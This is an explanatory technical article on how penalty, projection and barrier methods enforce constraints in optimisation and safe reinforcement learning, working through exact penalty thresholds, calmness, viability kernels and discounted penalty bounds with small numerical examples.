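# How penalty, projection and barrier methods enforce safety constraints in optimisation, and what each guarantees

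## The constraint, the guarantee and the three methods

Constrained optimisation means finding the best solution to a problem among those that meet given conditions. An engineer may want the lightest bridge that still carries its load, or a haulage firm the cheapest timetable that keeps every driver within legal hours. Safety conditions rule out some solutions, however well those solutions score otherwise. Penalty methods worsen the scores of unsafe solutions, projection methods move each step back to the nearest safe point, and barrier methods worsen a solution's score without limit as it approaches the edge of the safe region. Engineers and computer scientists use all three to solve ordinary numerical problems, train neural networks and control agents, such as robots, that act over time. The methods differ in what they guarantee, and "safe" can refer to several guarantees that are easy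 to confuse.

### A small problem

In its usual form a constrained problem asks for the x that minimises f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0. The quantity f(x) is the objective. The constraint function g(x) is zero or negative exactly when x is safe. One example is enough to show most of what follows:

minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1.

Here f(x) = (x − 2)² and g(x) = x − 1. The feasible set, or safe set, contains every x that satisfies the constraint, which here means x ≤ 1. Without the constraint the best choice would be x = 2, where the objective is zero, but 2 is unsafe. The objective falls as x rises towards 2, so the best safe point is x = 1, with an objective of 1.

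The violation is the amount by which a solution breaks the constraint, max(0, g(x)). At x = 1.5 it is 0.5. Unlike g(x), the violation doesn't measure the room left before the limit, so at x = 0, where g(x) = −1, it is 0.

A solver usually approaches the answer through a series of trial solutions, called iterates. Gradient descent, the most common scheme, steps against the slope of the objective by an amount proportional to that slope. With a step size of 0.25 and a start at x = 0, its iterates on the objective alone are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and the second is already outside the safe set.

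The Lagrange multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the best objective value improves as the constraint is relaxed. If the limit rises from 1 to 1 + u, the best safe point moves to 1 + u and the objective there is (1 − u)², which is about 1 − 2u for small u. The multiplier is therefore 2. Suppose the constraint is replaced by a term that adds 2 to the objective for each unit x is above the limit of 1 and subtracts 2 for each unit it is below. The best point is still x = 1, so the solver gains nothing by moving in either direction. If the limit were 3, the best point would be x = 2 with or without the constraint, so relaxing the limit would bring no gain and the multiplier would be zero.

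### Penalty, projection and barrier

A penalty method drops the constraint, adds a penalty to the objective and minimises the sum over all x. The penalty is a coefficient c, called the penalty coefficient, times a measure of how unsafe x is. If that measure is the violation, the sum is (x − 2)² + c·max(0, x − 1), which equals the original objective at every safe point. Many people who train neural networks instead multiply c by the constraint function itself, which gives (x − 2)² + c(x − 1). This weighted-sum penalty lowers the total at x = 0 by c, so it also favours points that are safer than the constraint requires. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise the use of the weighted sum with a fixed coefficient in deep learning, and explicitly exclude the classical methods that penalise the violation from this criticism. If c is small, an unsafe point can still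 have the lowest total. The threshold penalty is the coefficient above which every unsafe point has a higher total than the best safe point.

Projection leaves the objective unchanged and corrects the position. The solver takes an ordinary step and, if the new point is unsafe, replaces it with the nearest point in the feasible set. In the small problem, projection replaces x with the smaller of x and 1, so if gradient descent steps from 1 to 1.5, projection moves it back to 1. With many variables and an awkwardly shaped feasible set, finding the nearest safe point is itself an optimisation problem, which the solver must solve at every step.

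A barrier method also adds a term to the objective, but the term acts inside the safe set. The log barrier for the small problem is −μ·log(1 − x), where 1 − x is the remaining margin and μ is a small positive number. With μ = 1 the added term is 2.3 at x = 0.9, 4.6 at x = 0.99 and 6.9 at x = 0.999, and it tends to infinity as x approaches 1. The logarithm is undefined when x is 1 or more, so the solver has to start at a point with some margin. It usually solves the problem several times, with a smaller μ each time.

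### What a method can promise

Someone who claims that a method "enforces" a safety constraint may mean any of four things:

- The optimum is safe. The point with the lowest total, once the penalty or barrier is in place, lies in the feasible set.
- The returned solution is safe. The point at which the solver actually stops lies in the feasible set.
- Every iterate is safe. No trial solution on the way to the answer leaves the feasible set.
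- A running system is safe at every moment. Once a machine operates under the chosen solution, it never enters an unsafe condition.

A guarantee about the optimum may not hold for the point the solver returns, because the solver may never reach the optimum. It may run out of time, or stop at x = 1.0001 because its tolerance allows that. Such small violations are often acceptable, as Ramirez and colleagues note, but this depends on what x stands for. Even if the returned solution is safe, the search may have spent most of its time outside the safe set. Unsafe iterates do no harm if the search runs only inside a computer, but they can break a real robot if each iterate is a trial on it. For this reason Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, ask for safety during learning as well as for the finished controller.

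Each of these guarantees also comes in different strengths. Brunke and colleagues write the condition for safety at time k as c_k ≤ 0 and rank three levels of safety. At the highest level, the condition holds at every time step. At the middle level, it holds at each step with probability at least p. At the lowest level, the method only encourages safety, for instance with a penalty, or bounds the expected total of c_k over a whole run. A bound on an average ranks no higher than a penalty because it guarantees little about any single run.

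The probability of staying safe at each step is also not the same as the probability of staying safe for a whole run. If a robot is safe with probability 99% at each of 100 steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe step in the run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Preference or requirement

Before comparing methods, a designer has to decide what the constraint means. If x in the small problem is the pressure in a boiler whose shell may burst above 1, a solution at 1.2 is worthless, whatever its objective value. If x is instead the noise of a fan that people nearby begin to notice at 1, a solution at 1.2 may be a sensible compromise. The formulas are identical in the two cases, so mathematics alone cannot determine which one applies.

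Ramirez and colleagues treat this as the first decision, and a conceptual one. They recommend penalties for soft preferences, for regularisers (terms that discourage, say, needlessly complicated models) and for proxy quantities that have no clear threshold. They think a non-negotiable requirement belongs in the problem as a constraint with a stated level, partly for the sake of accountability. Anyone can check a stated level, and raising it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. In their example, a language model must produce no unsafe responses. Under a fixed penalty, it may produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that appears nowhere in the written problem.

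The small problem confirms one of their points. In the weighted sum (x − 2)² + c(x − 1), changing the limit from 1 to another number shifts the total by the same constant at every x, so the x that minimises the sum depends on the coefficient c but not on the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues also describe objections to hard limits. A hard limit can draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants. And when a constraint depends on data, a model may satisfy it on the training data but break it on new cases. They reply to this second objection that penalties generalise no better. That seems right, but a stated limit helps only if somebody also measures whether the finished model keeps to it.

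### Agents that act over time

The solver in the small problem picks one number, but a robot or a game-playing program makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through experience, usually by trial and error.

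The agent's objective is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99.

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below a limit. This has the same form as the small problem, with the policy in place of x. The constraint function is the expected discounted cost minus the limit, the feasible set is the set of policies that meet the limit, and the iterates are the successive policies that training produces.

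*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write the limit and calls the expected total one of the most popular. It attributes this popularity to costs adding up in the same way as rewards, which lets an algorithm combine the two into a single sum. The weakness of the expected total is that it averages over runs. A limit of 10 on the expected cost allows a policy with a cost of 10 in every run, but also one with no cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining run.

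A designer can limit the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during a run. Wachi and colleagues consider this formulation hard to solve directly, and most researchers replace it with an easier one. They usually rely on the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to build a cost function. For a run with time steps 0 to T and a tolerated probability δ, the function assigns 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step. The total over the run is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. For 100 steps and a tolerance of 5%, the values are 0.9995 for an unsafe step and −0.0005 for a safe one.

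That argument is exact only without discounting. With γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of the order of δT(1 − γ), unless the designer tightens the constants. The converse also fails, because a policy can meet the probability limit and still violate the easier constraint. For example, a policy that spends 50 steps in an unsafe state in 4% of its runs, and none in the rest, meets the 5% tolerance. But its expected number of unsafe steps is 2, which is forty times the limit under the easier, cost-based constraint.

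Constraints that must hold with probability 1 are stricter still. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers such constraints when they apply even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as uses for constraints that apply at every step. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total cost can also become a limit on each step if the agent tracks its remaining budget. Without discounting, an agent that has used 7 of a budget of 10 may use at most 3 on its next action. Stricter constraints usually make the agent safer but lower its reward.

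The way a constraint is formulated tends to correlate with when the guarantee applies. In a survey from early 2024, Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm's safety guarantee covers training, the policy after training, or neither. Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment under a limit on expected total cost, they list only one, DOPE, as having a guarantee during training, and many as having no safety guarantee at all. Among those that limit the cost of every step with probability 1, all but one have a guarantee both during and after training, though the list of algorithms has surely grown since.Ic constraint in the problem statement therefore does not ensure that the policies an algorithm tries during training obey it.

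### States from which failure is still avoidable

Checking at each moment that a moving system has not yet failed is not enough to keep it safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes safety as never entering a set of failure states, and points out that some states outside this set lead to failure whatever the controller does.

A car drives straight towards a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is still moving at 20 m/s when it is 39 metres from the wall, it satisfies a constraint that only requires the distance to be positive, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall about 3.4 seconds later at about 3.2 m/s.

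The viability kernel is the set of states from which failure can be avoided forever. For the car, a state is a distance d and a speed v, and the kernel contains the states in which d is at least v²/10, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. This gives a better constraint function, v²/10 − d. At 39 metres and 20 m/s its value is +1, so the state counts as unsafe. Massiani and colleagues call the kernel the largest safe set. A system can stay in it indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within a finite time.

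A state is in the kernel if some controller can avoid failure from there, but the controller in use may not be one that does. At 41 metres and 20 m/s the car is in the kernel, but after a tenth of a second without braking it has travelled 2 metres and is outside. A running system is therefore guaranteed to be safe at every moment only if it starts in the kernel and its policy keeps it there.

It also requires knowing where the kernel is, which depends on the machine and its surroundings. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s doubles to 80 metres, and a car at 60 metres that would be safe in the dry can no longer stop in time. Massiani and colleagues note that such sets are often difficult to compute for complicated systems. It is also often difficult to find a valid control barrier function, a function of the state that limits how fast a system may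 approach the edge of its safe set.

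## Making a penalty large enough that unsafe solutions lose

A designer can replace a safety constraint with a penalty on violations, such as excess pressure in a boiler or too little stopping distance for a car approaching a wall. This works only if, for every unsafe solution, the penalty is larger than any improvement in the objective over the best safe solution.

### The threshold as a ratio

Write f* for the objective at the best safe point and v(x) for the violation at x. With a penalty coefficient c, the total at x is f(x) + c·v(x). The violation at the best safe point is zero, so the total there is f*. An unsafe x has a higher total than this exactly when c·v(x) is larger than f* − f(x), which means

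c > (f* − f(x)) / v(x).

The numerator is the improvement in the objective from breaking the constraint, and the denominator is the size of the violation. The threshold penalty is the largest value of this ratio over all unsafe x, or its least upper bound if there is no largest value.

In the small problem, which minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, f* is 1. At an unsafe point x = 1 + v, the gain is 1 − (1 − v)², or 2v − v², so the gain per unit of violation is 2 − v. This ratio rises towards 2 as v shrinks to zero, so the threshold is 2. With c = 1, the unsafe point x = 1.5 has the lowest total, 0.75, compared with 1 at x = 1. From c = 2 upwards, x = 1 has the lowest total.

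A penalty is exact if, at some finite coefficient, its minimisers are the solutions of the constrained problem. Jiao, Pham and Tuyen (2025), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Optimization with Unbounded Constraint Sets*, prove that such a coefficient exists if and only if the ratio has an upper bound, and that every coefficient above that bound then works. The result doesn't require a continuous objective or a bounded feasible set, and it holds for any measure of violation that is zero at safe points and positive elsewhere.

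The same inequality limits how far the solution a solver returns can violate the constraint. If the coefficient c is above the threshold c*, and the solver stops within δ of the lowest total, f*, then the total at that point is at most f* + δ. With the coefficient c*, the total there would be at least f*. Subtracting gives a violation of at most δ/(c − c*). In the small problem with c = 4 and δ = 0.01, the returned x can be at most 0.005 over the limit. When c is only just above c*, the optimum is safe, but the bound on the returned point's violation is weak.

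In practice nobody knows f* before solving the problem, so a designer has to work with an upper bound on the ratio. Suppose that moving a unit of distance changes the objective by at most L, and that the distance from any unsafe x to the feasible set is at most κ·v(x). Moving from x to the nearest safe point then raises the objective by at most Lκ·v(x). The objective there is at least f*, so the objective at x is at most Lκ·v(x) below f*, and any coefficient above Lκ is large enough. The core of this argument is a theorem by F. H. Clarke, and *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) recommends its proof to every student of the subject.

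The threshold also depends on the units. Measuring the objective in cents instead of euros multiplies the threshold by 100, and measuring the violation in millimetres instead of metres divides it by 1,000. A coefficient that worked on one problem is therefore a poor guide to the coefficient another problem needs.

### The exact penalty theorem

For convex problems, the Lagrange multiplier gives the threshold. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with (x − 2)². When the objective and constraint functions are all convex, each further relaxation of a limit brings a smaller gain than the last, so the ratio of gain to violation is highest for very small violations, where it approaches the multiplier. In the small problem, the ratio is 2 − v and the multiplier is 2.

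I. I. Eremin and Willard Zangwill published the first exact penalty theorems for convex problems in 1966 and 1967. In Burke's more general version, the best safe point minimises the total whenever the coefficient is at least as large as the multiplier. If the coefficient is strictly larger, only solutions of the constrained problem minimise the total. The difference matters for linear objectives, such as minimising −2x subject to x ≤ 0. The multiplier is 2, and with c = 2 every unsafe point x > 0 has the same total as x = 0.

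The theorem applies only if a multiplier exists. In a convex problem with inequality constraints, one exists if some point satisfies every constraint with strict inequality.

With several constraints, the bound depends on how the designer combines the violations. The coefficient must exceed the largest multiplier if the penalty adds the violations up, or the sum of the multipliers if it uses only the largest violation. For example, minimising −2x − 3y subject to x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 gives multipliers of 2 and 3. Raising both variables to 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.5, but the largest violation is only 0.1, so a penalty on the largest violation needs a coefficient above 5. If the penalty adds the violations up, a coefficient above 3 is enough, because the objective falls by at most 3 per unit of total violation, when y alone is raised.

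The multiplier, like f*, is usually unknown in advance. Zangwill's version of the theorem, as Burke reports it, gives a bound that doesn't require the multiplier. If a point x₀ satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least m, any coefficient above (f(x₀) − f* + 1)/m is large enough. In the small problem, x₀ = 0 has an objective of 4 and a margin of 1, so the bound is (4 − 1 + 1)/1 = 4, twice the true threshold. The formula still contains f*, but the designer can replace it with a lower bound on the objective. Since (x − 2)² is never negative, the designer can replace f* with 0 and use any coefficient above 5 without solving the problem first.

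Without convexity, the theorem holds only locally. A strict local minimum of the constrained problem is a safe point with a lower objective than all other safe points nearby. In 1969 T. Pietrzykowski showed that, for a large enough coefficient, such a point is also a strict local minimum of the total, provided that the functions are differentiable there and the slopes of the constraint functions are independent of one another. Shih-Ping Han and Olvi Mangasarian weakened the condition on the slopes in 1979. Both results cover only points close to the solution, so an unsafe point further away may have a lower total.

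Dolgopolik (2016), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, identifies the smallest coefficient that works locally. It is the limit of the highest values of the ratio as the unsafe x approaches the solution, or zero if that limit is negative. The global threshold comes from the same ratio, but uses all unsafe points rather than only those next to the solution.

### Three penalties on the small problem

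Many designers penalise the square of the violation because the result is smooth and easy to differentiate. For the small problem, this quadratic penalty gives the total (x − 2)² + (c/2)·max(0, x − 1)². Setting its slope to zero for x above 1 gives 2(x − 2) + c(x − 1) = 0, so the minimiser is x = 1 + 2/(2 + c). The violation, 2/(2 + c), shrinks as c grows but never reaches zero. The table compares the minimisers under this penalty, a penalty on the violation itself, and the weighted sum.

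| Coefficient c | Weighted sum, c(x − 1) | Violation, c·max(0, x − 1) | Quadratic, (c/2)·max(0, x − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 18 | −7 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 198 | −97 | 1 | 1.01 |

The weighted sum has the correct minimiser only at c = 2, where the coefficient equals the multiplier. Below 2 its minimiser is unsafe, and above 2 it is further inside the safe set than necessary. A penalty on the violation has the correct minimiser at every coefficient from 2 upwards, so the designer can choose a larger coefficient than needed without changing the answer.

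In an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, tuning the coefficient of a weighted sum took seven full training runs. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its weights to be active. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then narrowed the interval with five more runs and stopped at 0.221, which left 50.5% active. That was within their tolerance of one percentage point but still slightly over the limit.

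The quadratic penalty is not exact because squaring a small violation makes it much smaller. At a violation of 0.01 in the small problem, the gain is 0.0199 and half the squared violation is 0.00005, so the ratio of the two is 398. This ratio grows without bound as the violation shrinks. Dolgopolik explains the problem more generally using slopes. A smooth penalty is zero throughout the safe set and positive outside it, so its slope at the edge is zero. If the objective is still falling there, a small enough step outside lowers the sum of the objective and the penalty. An exact penalty therefore usually needs a kink at the edge.

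Quadratic penalties are still useful if the coefficient can grow. Bertsekas and Koksal (2000), in *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions*, use one in a proof where the coefficient increases through 1, 2, 3, ... and the minimisers converge to the constrained solution. In the small problem, the product of coefficient and violation is 2c/(2 + c), which is 1.8 at c = 18 and 1.98 at c = 198, and approaches the multiplier of 2 as c grows. A designer can therefore use one run with a moderate coefficient to estimate how large an exact penalty would have to be.

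A designer who wants to keep the quadratic penalty can instead tighten the limit. If the penalty starts at 1 − m rather than 1, the minimiser in the small problem is safe whenever m is at least 2/c. With c = 200 and m = 0.01, the minimiser is exactly x = 1. The required margin depends on the multiplier, so the designer needs at least a rough estimate of the multiplier.

### The numerical cost of large coefficients

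Reducing the violation to 0.001 in the small problem requires a quadratic coefficient of 1,998. The curvature of the total, which is the rate at which its slope changes, is then 2 on the safe side of the limit and 2,000 on the unsafe side. Gradient descent is stable only if its step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, so the unsafe side requires a step size below 0.001. Starting from x = 0 on the safe side, the solver needs about 350 steps of that size to reach the limit, but it would need only one with a step size of 0.25.

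If the designer keeps the step size of 0.25, the solver moves from x = 1 to 1.5, where the slope of the penalty is 999, and the next step takes it to −248. It then climbs back towards the limit, overshoots and jumps away again. When the total swings by several orders of magnitude between steps, the coefficient is usually too large for the step size. One common remedy is to solve the problem with a small coefficient first, then raise it in stages, starting each stage from the previous answer. Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier during the search can work without a huge coefficient.

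A large penalty can also cause rounding problems. Computers often train neural networks with numbers that hold about seven significant digits. If the penalty term is 100 million, adding 1 to the objective doesn't change the stored total, so a good solution and a slightly worse one can get the same total.

An exact penalty needs only a moderate coefficient, but its kink can keep gradient descent with a fixed step size from settling at the optimum. With c = 3 and a step size of 0.25, gradient descent on the small problem moves from 0 to 1, then alternates between 1.5 and 1 forever. The optimum is safe, but every second iterate breaks the limit by 0.5. The overshoot here is at most twice the step size, so a step size of 0.001 keeps it to 0.002. To settle at x = 1, the solver has to shrink its step size towards zero as it runs.

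Burke describes a related difficulty for more advanced solvers, the Maratos effect, in which the kink of an exact penalty prevents rapid convergence near the solution. He lists several corrections that researchers had devised by 1991. Others designed smooth exact penalties of a different form. Burke called the use of penalties with kinks in algorithms a controversy far from resolution.

### When the multiplier is too small a guide

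Ramirez and colleagues use a problem with one variable to show how a weighted sum fails without convexity:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x from 0 to π/2.

The objective falls as x rises, so the best safe point is the largest safe x, π/6 (about 0.524). The objective there is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577.

The weighted sum, up to a constant, is cos x + c·sin x. Its graph over this range is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimiser is π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimiser is 0, which is safe but has an objective of 1 instead of 0.866. At c = 1 both ends have equal values, so no coefficient gives the correct answer, π/6. If c equals the multiplier, the weighted sum is proportional to cos(x − π/6), which has its highest value in the range at π/6.

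Plotting each x as a point, with cos x on one axis and sin x on the other, shows why the failure occurs. The points form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line towards the origin for as long as it still touches the curve, and the last point it touches is always an end of the arc. Ramirez and colleagues note that the same thing happens wherever the curve of best trade-offs bulges in this way around the limit. They add that a designer would need to know the curve there to check for the bulge, which would require having already solved the constrained problem.

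A penalty on the violation, c·max(0, sin x − 0.5), does have a threshold, and it follows from the ratio. For x above π/6, the gain is cos(π/6) − cos x and the violation is sin x − sin(π/6). The standard formulas for differences of cosines and sines turn these into

- gain = 2·sin((x + π/6)/2)·sin((x − π/6)/2)
- violation = 2·cos((x + π/6)/2)·sin((x − π/6)/2).

The last factor cancels, leaving a ratio of tan((x + π/6)/2). As x approaches π/6 from above, the ratio approaches tan(π/6), or 0.577, which is the multiplier. It rises steadily with x and reaches tan(π/3), or 1.732, at x = π/2. Any coefficient above 0.577 therefore makes π/6 a local minimum of the total, but only a coefficient above 1.732 makes π/6 the global minimum.

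With c = 1, for instance, the total is 0.866 at π/6 and 0.5 at π/2. If a designer computed the multiplier and almost doubled it for safety, the best solution would still be unsafe. The local and global thresholds differ by a larger factor when the limit on sin x is 0.1 instead of 0.5, because the local threshold is then about 0.10 and the global one about 1.11.

The bound Lκ works better here. The slope of cos x never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so L = 1. The distance to the safe set, divided by the violation, is largest at π/2, where the distance is 1.047 and the violation is 0.5, so κ = 2.09. Any coefficient above Lκ = 2.09 is therefore certain to be large enough, and this bound is only about a fifth above the true threshold.

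Even with a coefficient above the global threshold, the solver may return an unsafe point. The slope of the total at π/2 is −1 for every coefficient, because sin x is flat there and the penalty adds no slope. The total rises from π/6 to a peak at x = arctan c, then falls towards π/2. With c = 2 the peak is at about 1.107, so gradient descent with small steps goes to π/6 if it starts at 1.0 but to π/2 if it starts at 1.2. Raising c to 10 moves the peak to 1.471, which shrinks the range of starting points that lead to π/2 but does not eliminate it. Dolgopolik regards such unsafe local minima as very important in practice. A designer can look for them by running the solver from several starting points and measuring the constraint violation of each result.

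### Constraints with no finite threshold

In some problems the ratio has no upper limit even next to the solution. Take

minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0.

Suppose we want to minimise x, and the only safe point is x = 0. With a penalty of c·x², the total x + c·x² is lowest at x = −1/(2c), which is unsafe for every positive c. For example, c = 50 gives x = −0.01. At a negative x, the gain is |x| and the violation is x², so the ratio of gain to violation is 1/|x|, which grows without bound as x approaches zero. If the penalty is instead c·|x|, where |x| is the distance to the safe point, this ratio is 1 for every negative x, and any c above 1 puts the minimum at x = 0.

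The two penalties describe the same safe set, so the problem comes from how x² measures the violation. A designer can cause the same problem by writing an equality such as h(x) = 0 as h(x)² ≤ 0, because the penalty on the violation is then a quadratic penalty on h.

The failure also shows when the limit is relaxed. If the limit rises from 0 to u, the best point moves to −√u, so the gain per unit of relaxation is √u/u, or 1/√u. This rate is 10 for u = 0.01 and 1,000 for u = 0.000001. It grows without bound as u approaches 0, so the problem has no multiplier.

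A problem is calm at a solution if, for some constant α, relaxing the constraint by u never improves the objective by more than α·u at any point near the solution. The problem above is not calm, since the improvement is √u. The main theorem of *Calmness and Exact Penalization* (Burke, 1991) is that calmness and local exactness are the same property. A problem is calm with constant α if and only if the solution minimises, among nearby points, the objective plus α times the violation, where the violation is the distance from the constraint function's value to its set of permitted values.

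Calmness involves the objective as well as the constraints and can be hard to check directly. Constraint qualifications are conditions on the constraints alone that guarantee it. An inequality constraint is active at a point if the point is exactly at its limit. For problems with only inequality constraints and no further restriction on x, Bertsekas and Koksal's list includes these:

- The gradients of the active constraint functions are linearly independent, which means that none is zero or a combination of the others.
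- From the solution, there is a direction in which every active constraint function falls at a non-zero rate. This is the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition that Han and Mangasarian used.
- The constraint functions are concave (they are straight or curve downwards).
- The constraint functions are convex, and some point satisfies all the active ones with room to spare. This is Slater's condition.

The constraint x² ≤ 0 fails all four conditions. The gradient of x² is zero at x = 0, so no direction reduces the function. The function also curves upwards and is never negative. Bertsekas and Koksal prove that each condition on the list implies a weaker one, which they call pseudonormality, and that pseudonormality is enough for an exact penalty at a strict local minimum.

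A constraint qualification guarantees a finite local coefficient for every smooth objective, so a problem can fail the qualification and still have a finite coefficient for its own objective. If the objective above were x² instead of x, the solution would be zero without any penalty. Burke also shows that, for continuous functions and a finite number of constraints, under mild conditions there are limits arbitrarily close to the original one at which the problem is calm. Changing the constraint above to x² ≤ 0.0001 does produce a finite threshold, but it is 50, and with a limit of 0.00000001 it is 5,000. Penalising |x| needs only a coefficient just above 1, so changing the measure of violation is better than changing the limit.

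### Gains that outgrow the penalty

The ratio can also grow without limit far from the solution. Take

minimise −x² for x between 0 and 1.

The best safe point is x = 1, where the objective is −1. Moving to x = 1 + v improves the objective by 2v + v², a gain of 2 + v per unit of violation. Near the limit this is about 2, so any penalty coefficient c above 2 makes x = 1 a local minimum. But the gain per unit keeps rising with v. With c = 10, the objective plus penalty is lower at every x above 9 than at x = 1, and it falls without bound as x grows. Gradient descent diverges to infinity if it starts above x = 5. If it starts below 5, it moves towards the safe set, so a few successful runs can hide the problem.

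Adding the linear and squared penalties solves this. Squaring alone is not enough, because the ratio then grows without bound near the limit, as it did in the small problem. With v + v² in place of v, the ratio above the limit is (2 + v)/(1 + v), which is never more than 2, and for negative x it stays below 1, so a coefficient of 2 is enough everywhere. The linear term makes up most of the penalty near the safe set, where the squared term is too weak, and the squared term takes over far away.

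Jiao and colleagues turn this idea into a general theorem. It applies to functions defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, a broad class that includes all polynomials, absolute values and square roots. The penalty they use is c·(vᵃ + vᵇ), with a at most 1 and b at least 1. They prove that suitable values of c, a and b exist if and only if two conditions hold:

- whenever the violation tends to zero, the gain tends to zero as well;
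- whenever the objective falls without limit, the violation grows without limit.

One of their examples shows why raising the violation to a single power may not be enough. The objective to be minimised is −x² − y², the only safe point is the origin, and the measure of violation is x² + y⁴. Along the y axis the gain is y² and the violation is y⁴, so close to the origin the power must be one half or less for the penalty to outweigh the gain. Along the x axis the gain equals the violation, so far from the origin the power must be 1 or more. No single power meets both conditions, but a penalty that adds the square root of the violation to the violation works for every coefficient above 1.

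A penalty can also fail because it stops growing. Suppose the objective to be minimised is x, the only safe point is 0, and the violation is |x| capped at 1. With penalty weight c, the total at x = −1,000 is −1,000 + c. However large c is, a sufficiently negative x has a total below 0, the total at the safe point. A designer who caps a penalty to avoid very large gradients can create the same problem. If the objective has a lower bound, the cap does no harm far from the safe set, because the gain from violating the constraint is also limited. Jiao and colleagues show that when the objective f has no lower bound, multiplying the penalty by 1 + f(x)² can restore exactness, as it does in this example.

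Even when the objective has a lower bound, there may be no penalty weight large enough to make every unsafe solution lose. In a third example, the problem is to minimise e^(xy) subject to x = 0. The objective is always positive, and it equals 1 at every safe point. At x = −0.001 and y = 10,000, it is about 0.00005, so the gain is almost 1, about 1,000 times the violation. A larger y allows the same gain with an even smaller violation. Penalising a different positive power of the violation doesn't help, because the gain can stay near 1 while the violation tends to zero.

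These theorems prove that suitable constants exist but don't give their values, and the paper leaves applications to future work. It is often simpler for a designer to bound the search. If x in the problem of minimising −x² must stay between −10 and 10, the ratio is at most 11, so any coefficient above 11 is enough. More generally, if the search region is closed and bounded and the functions are continuous, the gain is bounded. The ratio can then grow without limit only as the violation tends to zero near a best safe point, and a constraint qualification at each such point rules that out.

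## Sizing the penalty for an agent that acts over time

For an agent, as for a solver, the threshold penalty is the largest gain per unit of constraint violation. Time affects both parts of this ratio. A car that is too close to a wall to stop may drive on for several seconds before it crashes, collecting reward until then. The penalty comes only at the crash, so discounting shrinks it.

Researchers who have calculated penalty thresholds for agents define "safe" differently. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, and Massiani and colleagues call a policy safe if it never fails from any state where failure is still avoidable. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, call a policy safe if no other policy is less likely to fail, so a safe policy may still fail often. All their theorems concern optimal policies, which training may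 never reach.

### A penalty at every step after failure

Thomas and colleagues assume a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The designer lists the failure states, such as a robot lying on the ground, but doesn't need to know which other states make failure inevitable. The theorem only requires a number H such that, once failure is inevitable, it happens within H steps whatever the agent does. For example, a car that is too close to a wall to stop will hit it in less time than full braking would take to stop the car. Braking at 5 m/s² from a top speed of 30 m/s takes 6 seconds, so H is 60 for an agent that acts ten times a second.

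Rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After a failure the agent stays in the failed state forever and receives −C at every step. Every action that makes failure inevitable then has a lower value than every safe action in the same state, provided that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares the best case after an unsafe action with the worst case after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent receives at best r_max for H steps and −C at every step from then on, for a discounted total of [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ). After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever and so receive at least r_min at every step, for a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the worst safe total to exceed the best unsafe total and solving for C gives the bound.

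For rewards from 0 to 1, the per-step thresholds are:

| Steps to failure, H | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 555 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 1.7 |

The thresholds differ so much because a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.003% at γ = 0.9. The agent also incurs C at every step from failure onward, so a threshold of 1.7 at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a single penalty of about 173 at failure.

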